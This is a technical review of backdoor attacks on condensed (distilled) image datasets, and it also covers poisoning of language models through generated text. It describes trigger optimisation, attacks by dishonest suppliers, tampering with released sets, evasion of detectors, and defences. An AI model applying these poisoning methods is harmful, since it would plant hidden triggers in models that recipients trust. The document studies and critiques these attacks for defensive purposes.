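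The size and transparency of the white trigger in this test were not reported. It was probably not the opaque full-size square, because that would have given a success rate of 0% or 100% in any single run. The triggers also worked with FRePo, another condensation method. The white trigger succeeded 83.1% of the time with ten images per class, and the optimised trigger succeeded 81.6% of the time with 50 images per class.

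Yang and colleagues do report poisoning rates, but their attack, SNEAKDOOR, also condenses one class again, so it needs more access than an attacker who can only poison the source images has. The table shows SNEAKDOOR's attack success rate, in per cent, at three poisoning rates.

| Method | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 77.6 | 93.3 | 97.3 |
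| IDM | 54.0 | 79.1 | 97.9 |
| DAM | 67.9 | 87.2 | 99.2 |

Clean accuracy changed little as the poisoning rate increased. Yang and colleagues list the need for a fairly high rate as a limitation of their attack. If an attacker with this much access needs to poison 10% to 30%, someone who can only edit the source data may need at least as much, although a different trigger could change that. The attacker in *InkDrop* (2026) has even more access and controls the whole condensation process, so that paper doesn't show how much someone limited to the source data would need to poison either.

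These results give little evidence about condensation at the scale of ImageNet. Chung and colleagues chose ten ImageNet classes at random, shrank the pictures to 128 by 128 pixels and condensed them with KIP. Both triggers succeeded every time, but the models' clean accuracy was only 15% to 17%, where guessing would give 10%. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues attacked SRe2L, RDED or the other methods built for the full dataset. Those methods might be more vulnerable, because their teacher could learn the backdoor before condensation can weaken it.

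### Does condensation remove backdoors?

Some papers treat it as known that condensation protects against backdoors. Chung and colleagues state in their abstract that recent studies have shown it can counteract backdoor risks in the source data, but they cite no such study in the paper. The abstract of *Poisoned Distillation* mentions an earlier view that condensed datasets resist backdoors, without naming anyone who held it. That paper and the closely related *Dark Distillation* (2025) argue against this view by tampering with finished condensed sets. Their attacks show that a condensed set can carry a backdoor, but not whether condensation would have removed one from the source data.

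The claim therefore seems to lack a clear source, but the experiments give it some support. Chung and colleagues provide the best comparison because they also trained a convolutional network directly on the poisoned source data. With the white overlay, the attack on that network succeeded 95.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on GTSRB. After condensation to ten images per class, the rates on the kernel model were 75.9% and 62.7%. Some of the drop may come from the change of model, but it is consistent with condensation diluting the trigger. The optimised pattern showed no drop on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded 99.8% of the time before condensation and 100% after it.

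Liu and colleagues do not report a comparison of this kind for NAIVEATTACK, so their eleven failures do not prove that condensation removed a backdoor that would otherwise have worked. That is a reasonable guess, though, because they chose their 1% poisoning rate to match common practice in ordinary backdoor research.

Condensation often seems to remove a small, fixed trigger that an attacker has put on about 1% of the images. Removal is most likely with gradient matching, or when the downstream model differs from the one used in condensation. The same is not true of large or optimised triggers, or of high poisoning rates.

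Even in favourable conditions, the protection is too unpredictable to rely on. Liu and colleagues used the nested method on CIFAR-10 with two networks, keeping the same four-pixel square and 1% of poisoned images for each. The attack succeeded 10.5% of the time with the small network and 69.2% of the time with AlexNet. An honest party that doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so it can't tell which case it is in.

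### Text sampled from a poisoned language model

Poison can spread less readily when developers train a language model on text generated by another model, a common practice, than it does through condensation. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models and collected their answers to ordinary queries. The models had learned the planted behaviour, but less than 0.1% of the generated text contained the poison. At most 0.24% of the queries in the collections they examined related to the poisoned topics. They argue that even a poisoning rate of 40% would not help an attacker who cannot influence the queries. Condensation compares the synthetic data with the source data, including the poisoned examples, so leaving the poison out raises the loss, whereas sampling passes on only what the queries bring up. However, the team greatly increased the share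 of poisoned text by hiding the poison inside otherwise ordinary training answers. Rewriting existing text is also riskier than sampling new text, because the rewriting model works from the poisoned passage itself. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting removed artificial strings but kept about two thirds of the false or slanted claims that an attacker might plant.

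## What can a dishonest supplier of condensed data do?

A dishonest supplier who runs the condensation can plant a backdoor that works almost every time and barely changes the downstream model's clean accuracy. Someone who has only the finished set can also plant one, but this often lowers accuracy noticeably. The experiments behind both claims used small images and, in most cases, between one and 50 condensed images per class.

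Liu and colleagues describe two ways a customer could end up with a dishonest supplier. The customer might send its own dataset to someone else to condense, or buy a condensed set because the original, with millions of images, would cost more. Either way, the supplier controls the condensation but not how the customer trains a model.

### Marking a finished image

The crudest attack is to condense clean data as usual and then add a trigger to some of the results. When Liu and colleagues did this to one of 100 condensed images, the attack succeeded only 15.2% of the time. It also reduced accuracy on clean data to 40.5%, compared with about 48% for their other attacks in the same setting.

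The small size of the set explains both results. Each condensed image stands in for 500 source images, so spoiling one does far more damage than spoiling one source image. When only one image carries the trigger, training gives the model little basis for linking the label to those few pixels rather than to the rest of the picture. Marking more images would lower accuracy further, and a customer, who can look through all 100 images in a few minutes, would be more likely to notice the marks.

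### Readjusting the trigger during condensation

The supplier can instead poison the source data and let condensation carry the trigger into the synthetic images. This failed in most of Liu and colleagues' tests when the trigger was a fixed white square, as the previous section described. In their stronger attack, DOORPING, the attacker keeps changing the trigger's pixels during condensation so that the network used for condensation responds strongly to them. The source images carry the updated trigger in the next round.

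The earlier calculation for distribution matching suggests why this helps. The penalty for leaving a flaw out grows with the square of the distance between corrupt and clean features. If a better trigger moves the features of marked images three times as far, the penalty becomes nine times as large, even though the attacker marks no more images.

The network also changes during condensation, so a trigger that works well at one point may not work well later. When Liu and colleagues optimised the trigger only once, the success rate fell sharply after several rounds.

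DOORPING was tested on the same 16 combinations of dataset, network and condensation method as the fixed square, again with a four-pixel trigger on 1% of the source images. It succeeded at least 97% of the time in 14 of them, including all those with CIFAR-100. Both exceptions used gradient matching with AlexNet, and their success rates were 81.1% on STL-10 and 69.3% on SVHN. These two results varied widely between runs.

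Clean accuracy changed little. For the nested method with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, it was 63.5% with the backdoor and 64.9% without.

DOORPING can fail when the condensed set is very small. With one image per class, gradient matching passed on the backdoor only 9% to 28% of the time, while the nested method passed it on almost every time. Poor condensed images only partly explain the failures, because on Fashion-MNIST the images from gradient matching trained models to about 54% clean accuracy, yet the attack did no better than chance.

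A model trained on one condensed set can also respond to more than one trigger. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues saved triggers from different stages of condensation and tested them on a model trained on the final condensed images. A trigger from early in the process still worked every time.

### Backdoors in other networks

A supplier may not know which network the customer will use. Liu and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of network on each poisoned set: the small convolutional network, a deeper convolutional network called VGG11, and AlexNet. The results depended heavily on how the supplier condensed the data.

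When the small network condensed the data by gradient matching, the backdoor attack succeeded every time against both other networks on all four datasets. When AlexNet did the condensing, the attack succeeded every time in three of the eight combinations of network and dataset, and between 2% and 35% of the time in the other five. Liu and colleagues suggest that gradient matching transfers well because it captures the source data in a way that doesn't depend on the model. The AlexNet results count against this, because AlexNet also used gradient matching.

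Transfer was poor for the nested method, but many of those results are weak evidence about the backdoor. For example, when VGG11 was trained on CIFAR-10 images made with the small network, the backdoor's success rate averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of 40 points over ten runs. Two runs at 100% and eight at 0% would give these figures. Clean accuracy was 10.4%, about chance, so the networks had probably learned to give every picture the same label. The condensed data itself had failed to transfer, so these runs did not properly test the backdoor.

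### SNEAKDOOR

DOORPING puts the same visible patch on every picture, which someone checking a deployed model's inputs could notice. SNEAKDOOR, which Yang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, makes a different faint pattern for each picture. It also exploits mistakes that models already make. If a model trained on the condensed data often confuses cats with dogs, a small change to a picture of a cat may be enough to make the model label it a dog.

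Yang and colleagues find the pair of classes that such a model confuses most, and train a second network to produce patterns that make it classify images of one as the other. They then add some of the altered images to the target class and condense that class again. They measure the poisoning rate against the target class alone, so the 30% in the previous section means 1,500 images for CIFAR-10, or only 3% of the whole dataset.

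They also derive a limit on how far the poisoned condensed set can differ from a clean one, measured by the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(S_{\text{clean}},S_{\text{poison}})\le\frac{L_f^2\,\rho\,(\gamma\varepsilon+\delta)}{\lambda\mu_R}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the poisoning rate, $\varepsilon$ limits how much the pattern can change a pixel, and $\gamma$ converts that change into a change in features. $\delta$ measures the distance between the source and target classes in feature space. $L_f$ limits how quickly the features can change, and $\lambda\mu_R$ is the strength of an extra loss term that keeps the solution stable.

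The formula shows why the choice of classes matters. Suppose $\rho=0.3$, $\gamma\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=1$, so that $\rho(\gamma\varepsilon+\delta)$ is 0.33. Halving the strength of the pattern lowers this only to about 0.32, while choosing classes half as far apart lowers it to 0.18. Weakening the pattern has little effect because, even when it is invisible, pictures of one class still carry the label of another.

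However, the original form of distribution matching has no stabilising term, so $\lambda$ is zero, which makes the denominator zero, and the formula gives no limit. A person might also notice something odd even when the discrepancy is small.

### InkDrop

*InkDrop* (2026), by largely the same team, selects the pictures to alter more carefully. It picks a source class that a model tends to mistake for the target class, then alters only the pictures in it that the model already rates as relatively close to the target. Training penalises the network that produces the patterns for large changes and for changes that a model of human perception rates as noticeable.

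The table shows both attacks on data condensed by distribution matching with the small network, at 50 images per class. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent. The second column is for a fixed trigger that failed, so its clean accuracy roughly indicates the accuracy of a model without a backdoor.

| Dataset | Fixed trigger | SNEAKDOOR | InkDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.2 / 11.3 | 62.6 / 98.9 | 62.2 / 99.7 |
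| STL-10 | 62.1 / 10.3 | 59.8 / 97.3 | 58.1 / 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 / 9.0 | 87.6 / 99.8 | 88.8 / 99.7 |
| SVHN | 79.9 / 11.1 | 80.0 / 100 | 77.5 / 99.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.7 / 7.0 | 50.3 / 100 | 47.6 / 100 |

The Tiny ImageNet accuracies are about twice what Zhao and Bilen reached with the same method and number of images, so the team probably used only some of the 200 classes.

SNEAKDOOR also succeeded at least 97% of the time with gradient matching, IDM and DataDAM. DataDAM adds a comparison of the image regions a network responds to most. Yang and colleagues call it DAM, but it is unrelated to Choi and colleagues' Domain-Aware Module. InkDrop succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time across distribution matching, IDM and DataDAM, whether the supplier condensed the data with the small network or a version of AlexNet.

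Both attacks transferred better than DOORPING had. Excluding gradient matching, Yang and colleagues tested SNEAKDOOR in 27 combinations where the customer's network differed from the supplier's, and its success rate was at least 90% in 21 of them. With gradient matching, SNEAKDOOR transferred less reliably, and in one case its success rate was zero. InkDrop's success rate was at least 96.7% in every combination where the networks differed.

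### How strong the evidence for concealment is

In Yang and colleagues' own comparison, the older relax-trigger attack also succeeded 94% to 100% of the time in nearly every test, so high success rates alone don't distinguish the newer attacks. The case for the newer attacks depends on concealment, and the evidence for that is weaker.

Yang and colleagues measure how closely an altered picture matches the original in two standard ways. The structural similarity index (SSIM) is 1 for identical pictures, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) rises as the average change per pixel falls. On CIFAR-10, fitting the pattern to each picture instead of using the same one throughout raised SSIM from 0.08 to 0.66 and PSNR from 60 to 73. Choosing the most easily confused pair of classes also helped. With an arbitrary pair, the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time, but SSIM fell to 0.13 and clean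 accuracy from 62.6% to 59.1%.

These two measures are hard to reconcile. If $e$ is the typical change in a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, then

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{e}.$$

A PSNR of 73 means that $e$ is about 0.06 levels. Rounding to whole levels would erase a change that small, and SSIM would be almost exactly 1. The calculation probably mixed two brightness scales, which would preserve the ranking of the attacks but make the absolute values meaningless. InkDrop's figures have the same problem. In a test of its components, the complete attack had a PSNR of 65 and an SSIM of 0.13, which does not fit the claim that its patterns are imperceptible.

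It is also unclear how much of the attacks' success comes from the backdoor. Both attacks train their patterns to fool a model that has never seen poisoned data, so the patterns might sometimes mislead a clean downstream model too. The main comparisons don't test the patterns on a clean model, though Liu and colleagues did run such a test. Poisoning must contribute something, because SNEAKDOOR's success rate rises with the poisoning rate.

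InkDrop's success rates may be based on as few as 30 test pictures. Many of the rates are exactly 93.3%, 96.7% or 100%, which match 28, 29 and 30 successes out of 30, and they don't vary between runs. An attack that works on 30 out of 30 pictures could still fail on up to about 10% of others.

The low scores for DOORPING in these papers should also be treated with caution. For gradient matching on STL-10 with 50 images per class, Yang and colleagues report a success rate of 22.7%, but Liu and colleagues had reported 99.8% with a similar small network. For IDM on Tiny ImageNet, the SNEAKDOOR paper gives DOORPING 8.9% and the InkDrop paper gives it 100%, with the same clean accuracy of 51.2% in both. Either at least one of those figures is wrong, or the two tests differed in a way that the tables don't show.

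### Altering a set that someone else released

*Poisoned Distillation*, published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, concerns a third party who intercepts an honest supplier's condensed set, alters it and passes it on. This attacker has no source images and does not know which condensation method the owner used. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint, *Dark Distillation*.

The main obstacle is that the backdoor has to work on real photographs, but the attacker has only synthetic images. The attacker therefore trains a model on the released set and uses it to create stand-ins for each class. The stand-ins look nothing like photographs, but the model computes similar features for both. The attacker puts the trigger on the stand-ins and adjusts the released images until a model trained on them learns to react to it. A second term in the loss keeps the gradients of the altered set close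 to those of the original, so the set remains useful for ordinary training.

This can take less than a minute, and it works far better than marking one finished image. With the small network, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99% to 100% for sets made with distribution matching, gradient matching, DSA and trajectory matching. Clean accuracy often fell, though, as the table shows for models trained for 100 epochs.

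| Source data and method | Images per class | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 1 | 27.8 | 25.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 10 | 42.6 | 35.9 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, trajectory matching | 10 | 51.7 | 37.8 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, distribution matching | 50 | 54.2 | 35.3 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100, DSA | 10 | 23.3 | 8.4 | 41.9 |

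The paper calls the losses acceptable, which is true of the first row but hardly of the last three. The attack tended to do more damage when the original set was better. Anyone who knew the owner's reported accuracy would notice a 19-point drop. The altered images would be harder to spot, because condensed images already look unnatural and the user has no original to compare them with.

The attack's success also depends on which network the attacker uses. When the attacker used the small network, the backdoor usually worked on VGG networks but was erratic on AlexNet. Average success on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class fell to between 18% and 77% when the attacker used AlexNet or a VGG network. The paper nevertheless describes the attack as highly effective across networks.

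### Condensed graphs

Similar attacks exist for graphs, which are datasets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another. *Backdoor Graph Condensation* (2024) explains that a condensed graph is harder to backdoor than an ordinary one because it keeps changing to suit the downstream model, so a trigger that works at one stage may stop working at the next. DOORPING addresses the same difficulty for images. If the attack succeeds, the finished graph contains no explicit trigger to find.

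### How realistic each attacker is

The table compares attacks on CIFAR-10 by what the attacker controls. Success rates are for a downstream model of the same design as the network used in the attack.

| What the attacker controls | Attack | Attack success | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the source images | Fixed white square | 10.5–69.2 | Very small |
| Source data and condensation | DOORPING | 99.9–100 | About 1 point in the example above |
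| Source data and condensation | SNEAKDOOR | 97.5–99.6 | About 1 point with distribution matching |
| Source data and condensation | InkDrop | 97.7–100 | About 1 point with distribution matching |
| Only the finished set | *Dark Distillation* | 99.3–100 | 2 to 19 points |

The first attacker is the easiest to imagine, because public image collections accept contributions from strangers, but also the least likely to succeed. A dishonest supplier faces few technical obstacles and mainly needs a customer's trust. *Dark Distillation* objects that owners are unlikely to poison their own data. That is a fair point about owners who also use the data, but it doesn't apply to a contractor who condenses someone else's dataset or a seller who would profit from controlling a customer's model.

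A customer is more exposed to a dishonest supplier if it doesn't have the source data. A customer who sent out its own dataset can have it condensed again elsewhere and compare the results, but a recipient who never had the source data has nothing to check the condensed set against.

The third party needs the least data but has to replace the file before it reaches the user. Such a replacement is plausible if people pass copies around informally, but much less so if they download the set directly from its owner.

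All of these attackers also need a way to feed marked pictures to the finished model. A fixed patch could perhaps be printed as a sticker, although Liu and colleagues only added theirs digitally. SNEAKDOOR and InkDrop compute a new pattern for every picture, so the attacker would have to alter the image file before the model receives it. That might be possible for photographs uploaded to a website, but it would be difficult for images from a car's camera.

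The papers on these attacks report no real case of a backdoor planted through a condensed dataset, and no existing market for such datasets. Liu and colleagues expect condensation to become a commercial service, and the other scenarios are also hypothetical. Demand may be limited for now, since coresets often do as well on large datasets and contain real photographs, which a buyer can look at to check the labels.

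## How can inherited flaws be found or removed?

The best time to remove a flaw is before condensation, while someone can still examine each source image and its label. During condensation, a robust average can keep rare poisoned images from affecting the synthetic ones, but it also excludes legitimate groups of images that are just as rare. After condensation, most standard backdoor defences either miss the backdoor or seriously damage the model. The evidence for this comes from tests that the attacks' designers ran on small image classifiers.

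### Filtering the source data

Many filters look for training examples that differ statistically from the rest of their class, either in their pixels or in their features. In the running CIFAR-10 example, where 9.2% of the airplane class has a white square, someone who looks at 50 random images from that class has a 99% chance of seeing at least one square:

$$1-(1-0.092)^{50}\approx0.99.$$

With 50 random images from the whole dataset, the chance is only about 40%, so it pays to inspect one class at a time.

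To remove the poison, the owner needs to find nearly all of it. One way is to train a classifier on trusted data and flag images whose labels differ from its predictions. The data should be trusted because a classifier trained on the poisoned images could learn the backdoor and classify the marked images as airplanes. Suppose the classifier flags 10% of the 5,000 real airplanes and 95% of the 450 relabelled images, which is 500 real airplanes and about 428 relabelled images. Deleting all of these lowers the marked share of the class from 9.2% to about 1.5%, but more than half of the deleted images are real airplanes, probably the more unusual ones.

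SNEAKDOOR's faint patterns would be hard to see, but this label check might still catch its images, because they show one class and carry the label of another. The check can't detect an attack that marks only real airplanes, because their labels are correct. Filtering also can't fix a biased sample whose labels are all correct. The owner has to add other photographs or give the rare ones more weight.

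*Robust Dataset Condensation using Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that cleaning the source data takes considerable time and computation and can discard valuable information. It instead proposes making condensation itself tolerate wrong labels, using contrastive learning, which pulls the features of similar images together and pushes others apart. This would remove the need for a separate cleaning step, but it addresses label noise, not deliberate poisoning.

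### Replacing the class mean

Distribution matching copies a rare mark because the mark shifts the class mean. Matching the median instead would leave the mark out. If a feature is 1 for the 9.2% of airplanes with a white square and 0 for the rest, its median is 0, so the synthetic airplanes would not show the square. Matching the median would also leave out the distinctive features of any legitimate subgroup of that size, such as seaplanes if they made up 9.2% of the class.

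The table shows the target each kind of average would give for a feature that is either 0 or 1. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest 10% of values before averaging.

| Images with the feature | Share of the class | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked airplanes, 1% poisoning rate | 9.2% | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| A legitimate subgroup | 20% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Marked airplanes, 10% poisoning rate | 53% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 |
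| Red zeros in a biased set of digits | 95% | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows show that a robust average can make a common flaw worse. When more than half the images in a class have the mark, the median puts it into the synthetic images at full strength. With the red zeros, both robust averages remove the few digits in other colours, which are the only evidence that colour doesn't matter.

A median also does little against a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Suppose a feature varies from one airplane to another, and the pattern shifts it by $\delta$ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the images. If $\delta$ is much smaller than the natural variation, the marked images don't stand out, and the median moves by about $\varepsilon\delta$, the same as the mean.

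Zheng and Li (2023), in *RDM-DC*, adapted distribution matching for poisoned source data. Poison shifts the target, and they add a calibration step to reduce this shift, which they call the "poisoned deviation". They report that this protects the condensed set with only a minor loss of performance.

In a supporting proof, Zheng and Li consider dropping every image whose features $r$ lie too far from the overall mean $\mu_P$ along one direction $v$:

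$$|\langle r-\mu_P,\,v\rangle|\ge t.$$

With a suitable cutoff $t$, the poisoned deviation falls from order $\varepsilon$ to order $\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. If 9.2% of a class is poisoned, this suggests a roughly 11-fold reduction, ignoring constants.

However, the proof requires the clean mean $\mu_D$ and the poisoned mean $\mu_B$ to be far apart:

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_B\|^2\ge\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},\qquad\alpha>\frac{2665}{576}\approx4.6,$$

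where $\sigma$ limits the spread of each group in any direction. For a poisoned share of 9.2%, the means must be at least $7.1\sigma$ apart, and for 1%, at least $21.5\sigma$. A trigger that strongly changes the features may meet this condition. SNEAKDOOR is less likely to, because it uses two classes that a model already confuses.

The starting images can also carry a flaw into the condensed set. If one of ten starting airplanes has the white square and the target for that feature is 0, linear matching lowers the feature by 0.1 in every image, so the marked image still has a value of 0.9. The owner can prevent this by checking the starting images (only 100 in this example) or by starting from noise, which somewhat reduces accuracy.

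### Protecting small groups

Methods that correct bias often do the opposite of a robust average. The reweighting method of Cui and colleagues, for instance, gives rare images more influence. *Group Distributionally Robust Dataset Distillation with Risk Minimization* (2024) applies a related idea called distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of minimising the loss on the source data as they are, this approach prepares for the worst case among similar distributions. In general form, the objective is

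$$\min_S\;\max_{Q:\,d(Q,P)\le r}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_{\theta_S}(x),y)\big],$$

where $Q$ is any distribution within distance $r$ of the data distribution $P$.

Suppose a class has a majority with 90% of the images and a minority with 10%. A model trained on one condensed set has error rates of 5% on the majority and 50% on the minority, averaging 9.5%. A model trained on another set has error rates of 10% and 15%, averaging 10.5%. Ordinary training favours the first set because its average is lower. The robust objective favours the second if $Q$ can put most of its weight on the minority.

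Poisoned images can also form a small group with a high loss. Raising the weight of neglected groups could therefore strengthen the backdoor, while discarding unusual images could remove a minority. The owner can't tell from rarity alone which images to protect, and so needs other information, such as group labels or a trusted sample.

### Why detectors struggle with condensed sets

Many backdoor detectors look for a small, odd cluster among many normal examples. In the poisoned source data, the variance of the white-square feature within the airplane class is

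$$0.092\times(1-0.092)\approx0.083.$$

If condensation gives all ten synthetic airplanes the same faint mark of 0.092, the mark's variance within the class is zero, so no airplane stands out. Comparing the airplanes with frogs or ships doesn't help much, because the classes also differ in many legitimate ways.

The small number of images also makes detection harder, because a detector has to estimate how much normal images vary. Ten images can vary from their mean in at most nine independent directions, while their features may contain hundreds of numbers. In the DOORPING tests, Liu and colleagues treated all the condensed images in the target class as backdoored, so a detector had no clean majority in that class to use for comparison.

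A small set is easier for people to inspect for anomalies, as *InkDrop* acknowledges, though they could still miss a faint mark.

### Nine defences against DOORPING

Liu and colleagues tested nine defences against DOORPING on the same 16 combinations as before. Some defences examine the trained model, some check or clean its inputs, and some examine the condensed set.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
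|---|---|---|
| ABS | Looks for neurons that strongly favour one class | Found none |
| Neural Cleanse | Looks for a class that a small pattern can easily trigger | All scores below the threshold |
| NAD | Retrains the model with a clean teacher | The model gave every image the same label |
| De-noising autoencoder | Removes noise from each input | Usually stopped the attack, at very different costs |
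| De-trigger autoencoder | Removes a known trigger from each input | Weakened the attack but badly reduced clean accuracy |
| STRIP | Tests whether a label persists when other pictures are laid over the input | Caught at least 89% of triggered images in 14 of 16 cases |
| SCAn | Looks for a class that seems to mix two groups | All scores below the threshold |
| Spectral signatures | Looks for outlying features | Backdoored images looked less unusual than clean ones in 11 of 16 cases |
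| SPECTRE | Uses a more robust search for outlying features | Accuracy between 20% and 100% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their attacks can get around these defences in practice, but their results for the de-noising autoencoder are more encouraging. On CIFAR-10 condensed by gradient matching, the autoencoder lowered the attack success rate with AlexNet from 100% to 1.3%, while clean accuracy fell only from 36.4% to 34.4%. With the small network, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% and clean accuracy only from 30.8% to 28.7%. But for the nested method with AlexNet, the same defence lowered clean accuracy from 63.5% to 26.4%, which few users would accept.

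STRIP also did well, wrongly rejecting at most 2.3% of clean images. It failed in two cases, both on Fashion-MNIST with gradient matching, where it missed every triggered image.

The attacker can respond with a trigger saved from an earlier stage of condensation. One such trigger succeeded 76.7% of the time, and STRIP missed 59.5% of the triggered images. Many of the missed images may have failed to fool the model, but at least 36% of all triggered images must have both passed the filter and fooled the model, because the two rates add up to 136%. The filter therefore reduces the threat but doesn't remove it.

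The NAD result probably reflects a problem with the test. Liu and colleagues retrained each model on 5% of the clean data, and its clean accuracy fell to 10% or less. When Chung and colleagues tried NAD in their tests with small white squares, it raised clean accuracy from about 23% to between 31% and 32%. NAD also seems poorly suited to condensed data. Five per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 2,500 images, or 250 per class, which is five times as many as in the largest condensed sets in these experiments, so a customer with that much trusted data has less need for a condensed set.

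Liu and colleagues tested SPECTRE under easier conditions than a customer would face. They gave it only images from the target class, with equal numbers of backdoored and clean condensed images. A customer wouldn't know the target class and would have no clean condensed images to mix in. Even under these easier conditions, SPECTRE's average accuracy over the 16 cases was only 61%.

### Defences against other attacks

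Chung and colleagues tested eight defences from an off-the-shelf toolbox against their own triggers. The table shows results for four that try to clean the training set, applied to CIFAR-10 condensed to 100 images. Activation clustering splits each class into groups according to its features, and the Strip cleaner adapts the STRIP input filter to training data. Each cell gives a ResNet's clean accuracy, then the attack success rate, in per cent.

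| Defence | 16 × 16 white square | 32 × 32 white square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 / 81.3 | 29.0 / 100 |
| SCAn | 26.4 / 49.7 | 28.3 / 66.7 |
| Activation clustering | 25.9 / 55.3 | 25.4 / 66.7 |
| Spectral signatures | 24.0 / 40.0 | 22.2 / 66.7 |
| Strip cleaner | 26.2 / 41.4 | 25.7 / 0 |

Chung and colleagues focus on the full-size square and conclude that the defences are ineffective. They say that every defence except NAD, which didn't weaken the attack, lowered clean accuracy by over 7%, but SCAn lowered it only from 28.95% to 28.28%. The Strip cleaner stopped the attack completely and lowered accuracy by about three points. Against the 16 by 16 square, all four cleaners weakened the attack and lowered accuracy by at most two points.

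These averages come from only three runs, and the results varied widely between them. The reported standard deviation for each 66.7% is 47.1, which matches two runs at 100%, where the defence failed completely, and one at 0%, where it worked completely. For the Strip cleaner on the smaller square, the standard deviation was 40 points.

Other defences were clearly harmful. For example, with a 4 by 4 square, fine-pruning, which removes neurons and retrains the model, lowered clean accuracy from 23% to 13% and raised the attack success rate from 25% to 73%.

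The optimised pattern, relax-trigger, was harder to remove. On CIFAR-10 with 100 condensed images, four of the eight defences did not lower its success rate, and three others reduced clean accuracy too much to be useful. NAD did best, but only cut the success rate by about half. On traffic signs with 2,150 condensed images, three defences made the attack more successful, and spectral signatures removed about 45% of the model's clean accuracy.

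Yang and colleagues found that three detectors, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, missed SNEAKDOOR. The highest Neural Cleanse score was 1.91 for both SNEAKDOOR and DOORPING, just below the usual threshold of 2. Neither team's table includes scores for clean models, so it's unclear whether a slightly lower threshold would catch these backdoors or just raise false alarms.

They also tested two defences meant to remove the backdoor. RNP prunes suspicious neurons, and PDB adds the defender's own backdoor during training to override the attacker's. The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success, in per cent, for data condensed by distribution matching.

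| Dataset | No defence | RNP | PDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.6 / 98.9 | 23.3 / 54.9 | 13.9 / 13.8 |
| STL-10 | 59.8 / 97.3 | 27.9 / 6.3 | 47.2 / 4.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.3 / 100 | 27.0 / 6.0 | 10.3 / 0 |

Across the 12 combinations of four condensation methods and three datasets, the best result was for PDB in one STL-10 case, where it nearly eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 12.6 points. In the other 11 cases, PDB reduced clean accuracy by more than half. RNP usually lowered accuracy less, but it left the attack success rate above 50% in seven of the 12 cases.

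In all these tests, the designers of an attack also chose and configured the defences, and an attack looks stronger when defences fail. The survey by Liu and Du reports Chung and colleagues' findings without retesting them. *Dark Distillation* leaves defences to future work. An independent team that tuned the defences for small synthetic sets might get better results, especially with input filters such as STRIP.

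### What a recipient can check

The recipient of a condensed set can first check who made it. A known supplier is less likely to have planted a backdoor, but an honest one may have condensed poisoned data without realising it. An attacker can also alter the file in transit, as in *Poisoned Distillation*. A digital signature from the supplier would expose such tampering, but not flaws that were already in the set when the supplier signed it.

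Users of a condensed dataset can also ask for records of its source data. Useful records would show where the images came from, who labelled them, how many belong to each subgroup, and how the owner filtered them. With these, users could spot an unbalanced sample or an open collection that strangers can edit, but not a trigger or a labelling error that the owner had missed.

Yang and colleagues recommend tracking where condensed data comes from and making the process reproducible. To repeat it exactly, an auditor needs the source data, the code, the starting images and the random settings. A clear difference between the auditor's result and the supplied set could expose a supplier who marked a finished image or changed the trigger during condensation. Small differences may come from rounding on different processors. If the source data were already poisoned, though, repeating the process would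 produce the same poisoned set.

Repeating the process is practical for distribution matching but much less practical for slower methods. A recipient who has the source data and repeats the process could use the resulting set instead of the supplier's. If privacy rules prevent the owner from sharing the source data, a trusted third party would have to do the check.

The recipient can also train a model on the condensed set and test it on real images not used in condensation, scoring each subgroup separately. This can reveal bias and systematic confusion between classes, provided the test images have reliable labels and don't share the source data's bias. If nearly every zero in the test set is also red, a model that relies on colour will look accurate.

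Small subgroups need enough test images. If a model correctly classifies 70 of 100 images from a subgroup, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{100}}\approx0.09.$$

With 1,000 images, it would be about three points. Testing on more ordinary images will not reveal a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger.

Leaked private records are the hardest flaw for a recipient to detect, because checking whether a record was in the source data usually requires already having that record. The owner can run membership inference attacks before releasing the condensed set, but the attacks can miss a leak. If the owner offers a differential privacy guarantee, the recipient has to trust that the owner added the right amount of noise or have an auditor examine the procedure.
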